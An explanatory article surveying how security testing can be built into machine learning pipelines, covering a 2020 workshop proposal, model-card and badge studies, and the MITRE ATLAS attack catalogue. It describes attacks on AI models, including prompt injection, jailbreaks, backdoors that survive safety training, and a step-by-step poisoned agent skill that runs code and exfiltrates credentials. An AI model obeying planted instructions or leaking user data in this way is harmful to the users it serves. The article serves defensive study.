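# Building Security and Risk Assessment into Machine Learning Development Pipelines

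## The 2020 proposal and the workflow it wants to change

Machine learning security protects systems that learn from data against people who want to cause errors in them, copy them or extract private information from them. It overlaps with ordinary software security because every model runs inside software. But a model's behaviour comes from its training data as well as its code, so attackers can target it in ways that don't work on conventional programs.

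In *Green Lighting ML*, a short workshop paper, Gupta and Galinkin (2020) argued that teams should run security checks on models automatically, inside the tools they already use to build and release software. Abhishek Gupta worked at Microsoft and Erick Galinkin at the security company Rapid7, and both also belonged to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Their argument centers on the handoff of a model from the people who built it to the people who will run it.

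### From an idea to a running model

*MLSMM* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2023), a scheme for grading how well an organisation secures its models, uses the nine stages of machine learning development that Amershi and colleagues listed in 2019. Three stages concern the data (collection, cleaning and labelling), and six concern the model (requirements, feature engineering, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring).

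Suppose a bank wants a model that flags fraudulent card payments. A product manager sets the requirement that the model catch as much fraud as possible while stopping no more than one honest payment in a thousand. Data engineers pull past payments from the bank's records and clean them, and fraud investigators label the fraudulent ones. The data scientists choose features from this labelled dataset (the amount, the hour, the distance from the last purchase) and train a model, often in a notebook, an interactive document that mixes code with its results. They then evaluate the model on data they held back from training.

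The data scientists then hand over a file of weights, the numbers the model learned in training, along with some code and an accuracy figure. A machine learning engineer packages these with the software libraries they need into a container, a bundle that runs the same way on any machine. Packaging is not a separate stage among the nine, though much of the hand-off happens there. Infrastructure engineers then deploy the container on the bank's servers. Whoever monitors the model sends its mistakes back to the data scientists, who retrain it. Companies that run these steps as an assembly line call this MLOps (machine learning operations), and *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025) puts the market for it at $2.2 billion in 2024.

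With large language models, the same sequence is often split between companies. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that one organisation may collect the data, another train the model and a third build the application. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had deployed or piloted AI agents, and 17 of them used closed models. The people who trained those models work elsewhere, and the teams receive only an interface and whatever the supplier chooses to publish. Some firms interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) could not assure their own clients that their AI systems were secure, because they had no way to verify their vendors' security.

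### Continuous integration, and why models strain it

Continuous integration (CI) is the practice of automatically building and testing software each time someone changes it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), a Microsoft interview study that shares its main title with the NIST taxonomy, describes the usual workflow. A developer commits a small change to the shared code, which triggers a build and a set of unit tests, each checking one small piece of the program. If the tests pass, the new version is automatically installed in a test environment and then in production, where customers use it. Security tools run at each step. The whole automated sequence is called a pipeline. A gate is a step that uses a stated rule to let a change proceed, hold it for a person to review, or reject it.

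A unit test for ordinary code usually has one right answer. A function that adds 20% tax to £100 must return £120, and it will do so on every run unless someone changes it. A language model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs. If a prompt draws out a customer's address one time in fifty, a single test will miss the leak 98% of the time, so a useful test has to repeat the prompt and set a limit on the share of failures. *AVISE* (2026), which presents a framework for testing the security of AI systems, cites a finding that most security testing frameworks for language models still treat each run as an isolated event. Even a model that always gives the same output for the same input, as the bank's fraud model might, gets some cases wrong, so somebody has to decide what error rate is acceptable before a gate can apply a rule.

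If the bank retrains on last month's payments, the model changes even though the code doesn't, so a pipeline that runs only when the code changes won't test the new model. Datasets and weights therefore need their own version numbers and pipeline triggers.

Attackers change their methods when a defence blocks them, so a list of known attack prompts goes stale, whereas a test of the tax function is as good next year as it is today. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds while trying to extract secrets from an application's system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives a model. They ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a filter in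 separate application code held. It checked each response against fixed rules before the user saw it, and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

Most of that team work for Swept AI, which sells verification of such defences, so a replication by someone with less at stake would be welcome. The result fits a broader point from Vassilev and colleagues. Widely used learning algorithms lack security proofs like those behind modern cryptography, so engineers adopt defences because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them. The result is somewhat reassuring for CI, because a filter with fixed rules is ordinary code that a team can test as usual.

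### Where the attacks enter

The table lists the main attacks and the stage at which each enters the workflow. The definitions largely follow Vassilev and colleagues, except that "prompt injection" here covers only what they call indirect prompt injection.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Example | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input so that the model misreads it | Marks on a stop sign lead a car's vision system to read it as a speed limit sign | Deployment |
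| Poisoning | Plants or alters training examples | An attacker buys a web domain that a public dataset links to and replaces the content | Data collection, labelling |
| Backdoor | Trains in a hidden response to a trigger | A fraud model clears any payment whose reference contains a certain word | Data collection or training; the trigger arrives after deployment |
| Model theft | Uses a model's answers to reconstruct it | A rival sends an insurer's pricing model thousands of invented customers and trains a copy on the quotes | Deployment |
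| Extraction of training data | Gets a model to reveal records it learned from | A chatbot trained on clinic notes finishes a sentence with a real patient's diagnosis | Deployment, though the records came in at data collection |
| Jailbreak | Crafts an input that gets past a model's safeguards | A user obtains forbidden instructions by asking for them as dialogue in a play | Deployment |
| Prompt injection | Hides instructions in material the model reads | A web page tells a shopping assistant to send the user's address to a stranger, and it does | Deployment, through documents, emails and web pages |
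| Supply-chain compromise | Tampers with an artifact that the team takes from outside | A team downloads a free pre-trained model with a backdoor already in it | Data collection, training or packaging |

Five of the eight (evasion, model theft, data extraction, jailbreaks and prompt injection) occur only once the model is running, when the engineers who know it least are in charge of it. Some exploit properties that those engineers cannot change. Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, so a sentence in a document can act as a command. Vassilev and colleagues compare it with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which text from a web form runs as a database command.

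Backdoors are hard for any gate to catch, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears, and a tester who does not know the trigger has little reason to try it. Researchers have found that backdoors in pre-trained models can survive fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) and additional safety training.

The older approach to security classifies attacks by whether they break a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three words that open the subtitle of *Green Lighting ML*. Jailbreaks fit this approach badly because they can make a model do something its owner has forbidden without leaking secrets or interrupting service. Vassilev and colleagues therefore add misuse as a separate attacker aim for generative systems.

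### The argument for automatic checks

Gupta and Galinkin start with the hand-off of a model from the people who build it to the engineers who deploy it. These engineers often lack the builders' detailed knowledge of how the model was made, so they are badly placed to judge the consequences if someone stole it, misused it or worked backwards from its outputs to its training data. They focus on uptime, availability and scale, and even those who understand general security well are unfamiliar with the threats to machine learning. Gupta and Galinkin think that many vulnerabilities enter at the hand-off rather than during development. To illustrate how little protection there was, they observe that very few of the interfaces that programs use to call a model checked anything about an input beyond its dimensions.

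Documentation ought to convey the missing knowledge. Formats for it existed by 2020, such as model cards (short, structured descriptions of a model and its limits), but few teams had adopted them. Gupta and Galinkin hypothesize that documentation takes too much work for the benefit it brings. People have to write the documents by hand, nobody requires them to, and without a common standard the documents are of little practical use to readers.

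They would therefore put the checks into the workflow, through MLflow, an open-source tool for managing machine learning projects, or something similar. They note that software teams tend to trust a product because of the "blue lights and green boxes" in their CI tools, without studying its documentation first. They expect people who deploy models to behave the same way and to use a signal if it takes almost no effort to read, like the badges for passing tests on open-source projects.

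A framework of this kind must achieve near-universal adoption, create standards for comparing implementations, and bring a community together to build up good security practice. Gupta and Galinkin also call for a method of scoring a model's risk, which would need definitions agreed across the field. The one precursor they name measures how much a neural network has memorised its training data, and they consider it much too narrow.

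None of this had been tested in a trial. The paper's section on future research lists the work still to be done, which is to build a prototype and test it with a few early partner organisations to find out whether the approach works. The claims are worded with "hypothesize", "predict" and "posit", so it is fair to read the paper as a set of predictions.

The claim about deployers has some later support, since participants in the *Trust and Transparency in AI* interviews identified mistakes that pass from AI builders to other teams as something that needs proper checks. The claim about builders is shakier, because people who know how a model was made may not know how someone could attack it. In a 2021 study summarised in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), Boenisch and colleagues found that 24% of the machine learning practitioners they interviewed had heard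 of none of the common attacks on a list that included evasion and poisoning. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals and found that a background in security was associated with concern about such attacks, while a background in machine learning was not. The sample is so small that this pattern is suggestive at most.

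Gupta and Galinkin partly concede that developers may not know the weaknesses of their systems, since they say data scientists need to understand these risks better. If developers do not know the weaknesses, somebody else has to write that knowledge into the automatic check. The community they call for to build up security practice then looks more like a precondition for the rest of the proposal than a desirable extra.

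Another difficulty is that someone has to decide how much risk the green box permits. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a level because it depends so heavily on how the model is used. A hospital and a film recommendation site could get the same result from the same test on the same model and reasonably make opposite decisions.

### What practitioners were doing in 2020, and since

Gupta and Galinkin cite the Microsoft interviews as evidence that industry was unprepared, and report that 22 of 28 companies did nothing to secure their machine learning systems. Their account differs slightly from the original study, in which Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed a developer and a person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations, including government bodies and non-profits as well as companies. Three government bodies did not give a satisfactory answer when asked whether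 they secured their systems. Of the other 25 organisations, 22 (88%) said no and three said yes.

The study's table records 22 of 25 organisations as answering "No" to whether they secure their models today. The accompanying text describes the same 22 as lacking the right tools and wanting guidance, which is a milder admission than doing nothing. The introduction puts the number without the right tools at 25 of 28. Because the table and the text beside it agree on 22 of 25, that is the figure to use.

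Other answers fill in the picture. Five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine learning libraries had already gone through testing against such attacks. Asked to name the one attack that would hurt them most, ten organisations chose poisoning. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect the memory of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was posting abuse within 24 hours of its launch. Nobody chose an attack on the supply chain or on software dependencies. (The counts for this question add up to 29, although each organisation had a single choice, so small differences between them mean little.)

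The sample left out start-ups, leaned towards security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare, and came mostly from the United States and Europe, so it does not show how common neglect was across industry. The neglect may also have been reasonable. One analyst in the study worried more about phishing and malware and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic", and *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a later survey of practitioners, concluded that security incidents involving machine learning were less common than ordinary ones. Some months before *Green Lighting ML*, Siva Kumar and colleagues had also written that they hoped tests for attacks on models would run inside the CI pipeline, so that engineers would not have to learn a process foreign to their daily work.

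More recent surveys show more activity than those interviews did. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. About 40% reviewed their tools periodically, 24% did so once, and roughly a third had no process. According to AB magazine, the sample was 804 executives, academics and cybersecurity leaders in 92 countries, who are likely to pay more attention to security than most. Official UK government statistics, based on a representative sample of British businesses, give a lower figure. In DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and only 24% of that group had any security practices for its risks. Both surveys cover organisations that mainly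 buy or use AI, and a "process" in either could be anything from a questionnaire to a full attack exercise.

Pan and colleagues offer the closest view of teams that build AI systems. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and collected survey answers about 86 agents in production or pilot use. The interviewed teams put quality and correctness ahead of security, and mostly relied on system design for safety, for instance by letting an agent read data but not change it. Of the surveyed agents, 69% retrieved confidential data. Of the 31 respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% used human review and 42% used rule-based checks. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected outputs) and depended on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between live versions.

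That is a more basic obstacle than the paperwork burden Gupta and Galinkin had in mind, because a green box needs a quick automatic test behind it. Teams that build coding agents have one, since they can check whether the code compiles and passes its tests. The only team in the interviews that let its agent explore freely ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment, with rigorous checks in its CI pipeline. Most of the other teams had no fast signal. One team, whose agent helps clinicians get insurance approval, learns of an error only when money has gone missing or a patient's approval is late.

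## Model cards and build badges as evidence about adoption

Gupta and Galinkin preferred automatic signals because they thought teams would neglect documentation but respond to something like a badge. Most of the evidence on documentation comes from Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing models, and the evidence on badges comes mainly from npm, a registry of JavaScript packages.

### What the documents ask for

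Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019. On Hugging Face, a model card is the text on a model's page, and its usual sections cover training, evaluation, uses, limitations, environmental impact, citation and how to get started. A datasheet is the equivalent document for a dataset. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a record of why the dataset exists, what it contains, how people collected, cleaned and labelled it, which uses suit it and which do not, and how its makers distribute and maintain it. The same work argues that no registry should accept a training dataset without a datasheet.

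The datasheet for the bank's fraud model would list the months of payments the data covers and describe how the investigators decided that a payment was fraudulent. The card would show how much fraud the model catches, and might include a warning against using it on business accounts if the training data had none.

Neither format has a section for security, so the bank could complete every section without mentioning that an outsider might copy the model by sending it enough payments. Studies of documentation therefore measure security only indirectly, through sections on limitations and risks. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* proposes adding a security section to both formats.

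### More cards, with less in them

Model cards have become more common. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found cards for 42.8% of the 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2022. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found them for about 40% of 55,280 models. By July 2024, the share was 60% of 765,973 models, according to *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025). *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found cards for 67% of 1.86 million models. The 2020 complaint that hardly anyone had adopted these formats is out of date, at least for public models.

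The complaint still holds for what the cards contain. In the 2022 data, 74.3% of cards had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% one on evaluation. Rao and colleagues searched the 2024 cards for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects, and found them in 64,116 cards, or 14%. In 52,983 of those, the developer had not filled in the default template. Excluding these and others that only pointed to another card left 9,668 cards with real content on these subjects, about 2% of the total. The equivalent share in 2022 was between 13% and 16%, depending on which of two conflicting counts in the paper is right. The number of cards with such content roughly doubled in two years, while the total number of cards grew fourteenfold.

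Developers rarely write about security even in the sections they complete. Privacy and security together made up 3% of the risks they mentioned, compared with 8% of the harms in a public database of AI incidents and 12% of the risks in a catalogue of academic work. The 3% figure is approximate because a language model sorted the risks developers mentioned into categories, but the gap is wide.

Much of the growth comes from developers who fine-tune or compress a well-known model and publish the result as a new one. Laufer and colleagues found that the new model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivative models have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". A short card is reasonable if it links to the original, but fine-tuning can change how a model behaves, so the original's warnings may not fit the new model.

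*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) is the most recent large measurement. It covers 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each, a cutoff that excludes most of the obscure copies. The researchers used an open-source tool to turn each model's public page into a bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of what went into the model. The inventories included limitations for 16.7% of the models and a safety-risk assessment for 9.8%. Nearly every inventory had a description, but only 211 descriptions (0.2%) contained more than placeholder text.

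The tool probably caused some of the blanks. It found no statement of intended use for any model, whereas *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* found such a section in more than half of the cards it sampled. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction rules may affect which fields appear. The descriptions still show why a gate should check more than whether the field exists, since that check alone would have let almost every model through.

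Popular models have better documentation. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the most popular tenth of 66,909 models with the bottom 80% and found that the popular models had longer cards, with more code examples and more links to papers. Among the 100 most downloaded models in 2022, 39% of cards covered limitations. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that usage instructions were the most common content in the documentation of 100 well-known datasets. People seem to write the parts that help others adopt their work and skip the parts that might put them off. A complete card is also weak evidence of quality, since *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found only a weak correlation between how complete a card was and how well the model performed.

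Gupta and Galinkin blamed the burden of writing. Liang and colleagues happen to have measured it, because a Hugging Face employee on their team wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each took about 40 minutes. That is not onerous for a model that thousands of people download, so the lack of any reward or requirement looks like the bigger obstacle. (A security section would take longer, because somebody would have to run the tests first.)

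The new cards may have brought in some users. The team compared weekly downloads for three weeks before and after the cards appeared, using 92 similar models as a control group. For the first 26 models, downloads changed by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the control group. For the other 16, downloads rose by 29%, while the control group showed no significant change. Thanksgiving fell in the first batch's follow-up period and may have hidden an effect. Because the samples are small, the experiment is only weak evidence that people read cards when choosing a model.

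### Which badges meant something

As evidence for badges, Gupta and Galinkin cite *Adding Sparkle to Social Coding*, a 2018 study by Trockman, Zhou and colleagues. A badge is a small image on a project's front page that shows, for instance, that its latest build passed. The study covered 294,941 npm packages with code on GitHub, a code-sharing platform, and found that 46% had at least one badge. It also surveyed 32 maintainers and 57 occasional contributors about what badges meant to them.

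The analysis first compared packages with and without a given type of badge. It then tested whether the badge added any information beyond what visitors could already see, such as a project's GitHub stars. Finally, it tracked packages for nine months before and nine months after their first badge. The table gives results from the second step, which adjusts for other differences between the packages.

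| Type of badge | What stands behind it | What went with it |
|---|---|---|
| Build status and test coverage | A service runs the project's tests | 18 times the odds of having any tests; test suites 18% larger where they existed |
| Dependency manager | A service compares the project's dependencies with the latest releases | 27% higher odds that all dependencies were up to date |
| Information (version, licence, coding style) | A looked-up fact or the maintainer's word | 17% higher odds that all dependencies were up to date; little connection with tests |
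| Support (mostly links to chat rooms) | Usually just an invitation to get in touch | Reported issues took 30% longer to close |

Trockman and colleagues explain the pattern with signalling theory, the branch of economics that treats a degree as a sign of ability. A signal is reliable when it is harder to produce for someone who lacks the quality it indicates. A maintainer who has no working tests must write some to get an honest green build badge, but anyone can paste in a badge inviting contributions. The support result is the least certain of the four because it is based on 826 packages and some requests may go to chat rooms that the study could not observe.

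A statement in a model card is like the pasted badge, because nothing checks it. If the bank states in its card that the model resists evasion, the reader has only the bank's word. A badge that turns red when an automated attack succeeds would be stronger evidence. To that extent, the npm study supports building checks into the pipeline.

In the study, though, build and coverage badges were a good predictor of whether a project had tests, but added very little to a prediction of how large its test suite was. A green security badge might likewise show that a team runs some attack tests, but not how thorough they are. The study also did not record what the badges displayed, so it counted a failing build the same as a passing one. Gupta and Galinkin cite the study for the claim that people place more trust in projects with passing builds and high coverage, but it did not test that claim. Its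 evidence on trust comes mostly from the survey, in which 88% of maintainers but only 53% of contributors considered badges a sign of quality.

Security badges were also rare. The build badge from Travis, a CI service, appeared on 31.5% of packages, while the badge from Snyk, which tracks known vulnerabilities, appeared on 0.3%. Snyk was a much younger service, which accounts for some of the difference.

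### Whether the badge did the work

Careful maintainers may be more likely to add badges. The nine-month histories offer limited evidence on this. In 1,761 packages that had at some point fallen behind on their dependencies, a score for outdated dependencies improved by a factor of about 2.5 when the first badge appeared, then slowly worsened again. But the improvement came with badges of any type, including licence badges, which have no bearing on dependencies. The maintainers were probably tidying up their projects and adding badges along the way, as Trockman and colleagues also suspect.

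Dependency-manager badges had one distinctive effect, which was to slow the decline that followed by about 80%. This may be due more to the service behind the badge, which notifies maintainers when a dependency changes, than to the badge itself. The study tried to separate the two for Travis, because a configuration file shows which projects use the service even if they don't display its badge. In that preliminary analysis, adopting the tool had similar effects to adopting the badge, and the badge seemed to add a small boost. Most of the benefit may therefore come from running the test, in which case a security gate could be worthwhile even if nobody outside the team saw its result.

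Displaying a badge does matter when it changes what other people do. After projects adopted quality-assurance badges, the share of outside contributions that included tests rose by 23% on average. Contributors may have wanted to avoid lowering the displayed coverage figure. The same motive can lead people to write tests that raise the figure but check nothing useful, a risk the study warns about. A machine learning team could similarly adjust its filter until it blocked the 200 attack prompts in the pipeline but remained vulnerable to new ones.

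Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, bought stars for a random selection of GitHub projects containing new Python packages and found no discernible effect on downloads or contributions. Inflating the download counts in a second experiment also made no detectable difference. Random selection rules out the explanation that better projects attract more stars, so this is stronger evidence about cause than anything in the npm study. The result is reassuring about fraud, but it is also some evidence against the 2020 argument, since developers did not respond to a visible signal that is easy to obtain. However, the manipulation was modest and stars measure only popularity, so a badge backed by a test could still have an effect.

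### Three routes to adoption

Build badges spread widely on npm through voluntary effort. About one in three new packages added a quality-assurance badge, but the rate had levelled off by 2017, well short of the near-universal adoption that Gupta and Galinkin ask for. The badges' visibility probably helped them spread. In *Heard It through the Gitvine*, Lamba, Trockman and colleagues (2020) found that observability, social exposure and competition all significantly affected the adoption of tools on npm.

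Defaults can reach people who would never volunteer information, as carbon emissions reporting on Hugging Face shows. In the 2022 data, 542 of the 639 environmental sections contained text that the training tools AutoNLP and AutoTrain had written automatically. The risk template, which needed a person to think about the answers, was left unanswered in 52,983 cards. The automatic emissions text reached only models trained with those tools, and just 2% of all cards had an environmental section. For security, the closest equivalent to this automatic text is a check that the platform runs itself, such as scanning uploaded model files for malicious code.

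Demands from buyers or regulators are the hardest route to assess, because none of these studies measured documentation before and after such a demand. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found that model cards from companies tended to be fuller than those on Hugging Face. Pressure from customers might explain the difference, but so might a legal department or more staff.

Licences are a rough comparison because they also impose conditions on people further down the chain. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the original agreement. Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 links between a parent model and its derivative and found that the licence changed in 15% of them, usually to more permissive terms. When Gemma's licence was replaced, the new licence most often had no such condition. They infer that the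 appeal of openness outweighs developers' fear of legal action. A bank that withholds payment until it sees a test report has more leverage than a developer whose licence nobody enforces, though the supplier may improve only the report and not the model.

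## MITRE ATLAS, a shared catalogue of attacks

A buyer who asks a supplier for a security test report needs to know which attacks the supplier tried. "Tested for prompt injection" could mean that somebody pasted a few hostile sentences into a document, or a program planted instructions in a thousand emails. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, publishes ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), a catalogue that gives such attacks common names and numbers. ATLAS is also a test of the community that Gupta and Galinkin called for, because outside companies and researchers supply much of its content.

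### From threat matrix to catalogue

ATLAS began as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, published in 2020, the same year as *Green Lighting ML*. The matrix took its format from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of the methods intruders use against ordinary computer systems. Rubinlake's *MITRE ATLAS Assess* describes the aim as orienting security analysts by presenting attacks on machine learning in the style of ATT&CK. That was a reasonable starting point, since few organisations in the Microsoft interviews understood such attacks.

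A tactic, in both catalogues, is something an attacker wants to achieve along the way, such as getting into a system or stealing passwords. A technique is a way of achieving it, and a sub-technique is a narrower version of a technique. ATLAS also lists mitigations, which are defences against particular techniques, and case studies, which describe whole attacks as sequences of techniques. (NIST's taxonomy, which Maia Hamin (2026) revised in a November draft, covers similar ground but sorts attacks by concepts such as the attacker's goals and knowledge.)

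When MITRE launched the ATLAS website in June 2021, the catalogue had 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). Fourteen of the tactics came from ATT&CK. By September 2025 there were 66 techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The data file for version 2026.05, last modified on 27 May 2026, lists 16 tactics and 101 techniques (MITRE, 2026). ATLAS gained about as many techniques in those eight months as in the previous four years.

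The latest figures for the other entries are second-hand. Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), a page from a security company, repeats MITRE's totals in August and also lists 77 sub-techniques. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, gives 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. Its count of 170 techniques seems to include sub-techniques but is lower than Expel's combined total of 178, so its numbers may come from a slightly older release.

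### A poisoned add-on, step by step

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that runs on a user's own devices and carries out tasks without constant supervision. Users extend it with "skills", packages they download from a registry called ClawdHub. In January 2026, security researchers showed that they could share a skill there containing a hidden malicious prompt. When an agent ran the skill, the prompt let the researchers execute any code on the user's computer. They also exploited flaws in the registry's programming interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.

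MITRE (2026) investigated this attack and three others on OpenClaw. Its report lists the techniques from all four attacks in one table, so matching them to the steps of a single attack takes some interpretation. The researchers demonstrated the first two steps below. The other two are consequences that MITRE considers possible.

| Step | Tactic | Technique | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user installs the poisoned skill | Initial Access | AI Supply Chain Compromise (sub-technique: AI Software) | Limit what the agent's tools may do |
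| The hidden prompt makes the agent run code | Execution | LLM Prompt Injection (sub-technique: Indirect) | Guardrails; restrict tool use on untrusted data |
| The code collects stored passwords and keys | Credential Access | AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | Limit the permissions of the agent and its tools |
| The agent sends them to the attacker | Exfiltration | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool | Human approval of actions; guardrails; restrict tool use on untrusted data |

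Splitting the attack up like this shows a team several places to stop it. A company that can't inspect every skill may still be able to make the agent ask a person before it sends data anywhere.

The mitigations are broadly defined, though. In *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024) at MITRE define guardrails as measures that limit a generative model's output. That definition could cover the self-policing models that failed in Deep and colleagues' experiments, and perhaps also the fixed filter that worked, so a team that records that it has "guardrails" has learned little about whether its own will work.

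MITRE had no mitigations for some techniques. Its table lists "Still Under Investigation" for malicious links, changes to the agent's configuration, and escape from the agent's isolated environment. These are the main steps of another of the four attacks, in which one click on a crafted link gave the attacker control of the user's machine within milliseconds.

### Choosing what to test first

No team is going to start with 101 techniques. Since September 2025, the ATLAS data has included a maturity rating for techniques, with three levels:

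- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red team exercise (a staged attack by friendly testers) or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** a real attacker has used it in a real incident.

In the OpenClaw report, MITRE rates the compromise of AI software and the exfiltration of data through an agent's tools as Realized. It rates the poisoning of an agent's memory, where planted text influences later sessions, as Demonstrated. A team with time for only a few tests before deploying a similar agent might start with a malicious add-on and an attempt to send data out, then test memory poisoning the following week.

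Real incidents can also reveal problems that standard tools overlook. Colter and colleagues describe one called ShadowRay, which involved Ray, a program for running AI workloads across many machines. One of Ray's interfaces didn't check whether users had permission to submit jobs. People disagreed about whether this was a flaw or a feature, so security scans left it out, and a pipeline whose only security gate was a vulnerability scanner would have missed it. Over seven months, attackers stole sensitive information and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, at an estimated cost to users of almost $1 billion.

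MITRE treats maturity "as a proxy for real-world likelihood", but it is a weak one. A single incident is enough for a Realized rating, so the label doesn't distinguish an attack that happens every week from one that happened once in 2023. Some attacks may also stay at Demonstrated because victims don't notice them, such as when a rival copies a pricing model through ordinary-looking queries.

The ratings can also vary with the source. PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the catalogue, lists prompt injection as Realized, while the OpenClaw report lists it as Demonstrated. The rating may have risen after February, or the report's rating may reflect what MITRE knew about OpenClaw in particular. Either way, a team should record the source and date of each rating it uses.

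MITRE also looked for techniques that recurred across the four attacks. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls them "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". The common ones included prompt injection, misuse of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration. These are sensible places to put a defence, but all four attacks came from security researchers within ten days, so they are weak evidence of what criminals usually do.

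### Who fills the catalogue

Much of the new material comes through Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started with member companies in June 2024. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 organisations, including Microsoft, Siemens, HCA Healthcare, five banks and several security companies, for the phase that ended in April 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not on the list, although they presumably see many attacks on their models before anyone else.

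In the project's first phase, one member, Verizon, pointed to an X user who keeps publishing jailbreaks for new models. Another, Standard Chartered, helped identify how attackers who can modify a model's weights can undo its safety training. The project has added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies to ATLAS. It also built new workflows for the wider community to propose entries or changes, and moved ATLAS to monthly releases.

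Secure AI also produced its first "rapid response report", a quick analysis of an emerging incident. This was presumably the OpenClaw investigation, which MITRE published on 9 February 2026, six days after the date it gives for the latest of the four attacks. That is soon enough to help a team still deciding whether to let staff install the agent.

Contributors often have a commercial interest. Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, worked with MITRE on the first 14 techniques and sub-techniques aimed at agents. Its researchers know the field and the entries may well be right, but a catalogue that grows this way will tend to be most detailed where vendors have products. A long list of agent attacks is therefore not proof that agents are a team's biggest problem.

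Victims have less reason to publish, so MITRE opened a separate channel for them in autumn 2024. Anyone can submit an incident through a public website. MITRE promises only to consider the submitter's organisation for membership of a trusted group that receives anonymised reports, although IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024) presents membership as given in exchange for incidents. MITRE modelled the channel partly on a database it runs for aviation safety data. Reports use a standard format for threat information, and Colter and colleagues want them to cover the affected AI artifacts, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the victim detected the attack.

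Neither the launch announcement nor Cunningham and Dotter's progress report 19 months later gives the number of incidents organisations have shared, so it is impossible to tell how much the channel is used. Organisations are still under little pressure to report. In October 2026 three US agencies listed ten practices for dealing with rogue AI agents, including reporting, but all ten are voluntary, as Townsend (2026) points out in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

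### The same label on two test reports

Each technique and case study has an identifier. Prompt injection is AML.T0051, according to MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection*, and its indirect form is AML.T0051.001. The case study of the poisoned skill is AML.CS0049. According to Ecosyste.ms' *mitre-atlas/atlas-data*, MITRE keeps the tactics, techniques and case studies in a public data repository, so a pipeline can look them up automatically.

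Suppose the bank buys an assistant that reads customers' emails, and both the bank and the supplier test it. Each pipeline labels every test that hides an instruction in an email with AML.T0051.001, and stores the label with the number of attempts and successes. The supplier reports 2 successes in 500 attempts and the bank finds 30. The shared label shows both teams that their results differ for the same kind of attack, even if one calls it "email hijacking" and the other "indirect injection". The bank can also list the identifiers it cares about and have a program flag any that the supplier never tested.

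The label needs a version number because MITRE renames entries. In September 2025 it renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" as "AI Agent Tool Invocation", so a search for the new name would miss results in older reports. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records a bigger change to ATT&CK, which split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment on 28 April. MITRE had said in 2024 that it would update ATLAS whenever ATT&CK changed, but the ATLAS file from late May still listed Defense Evasion. A team using both catalogues that month had two sets of names for overlapping goals.

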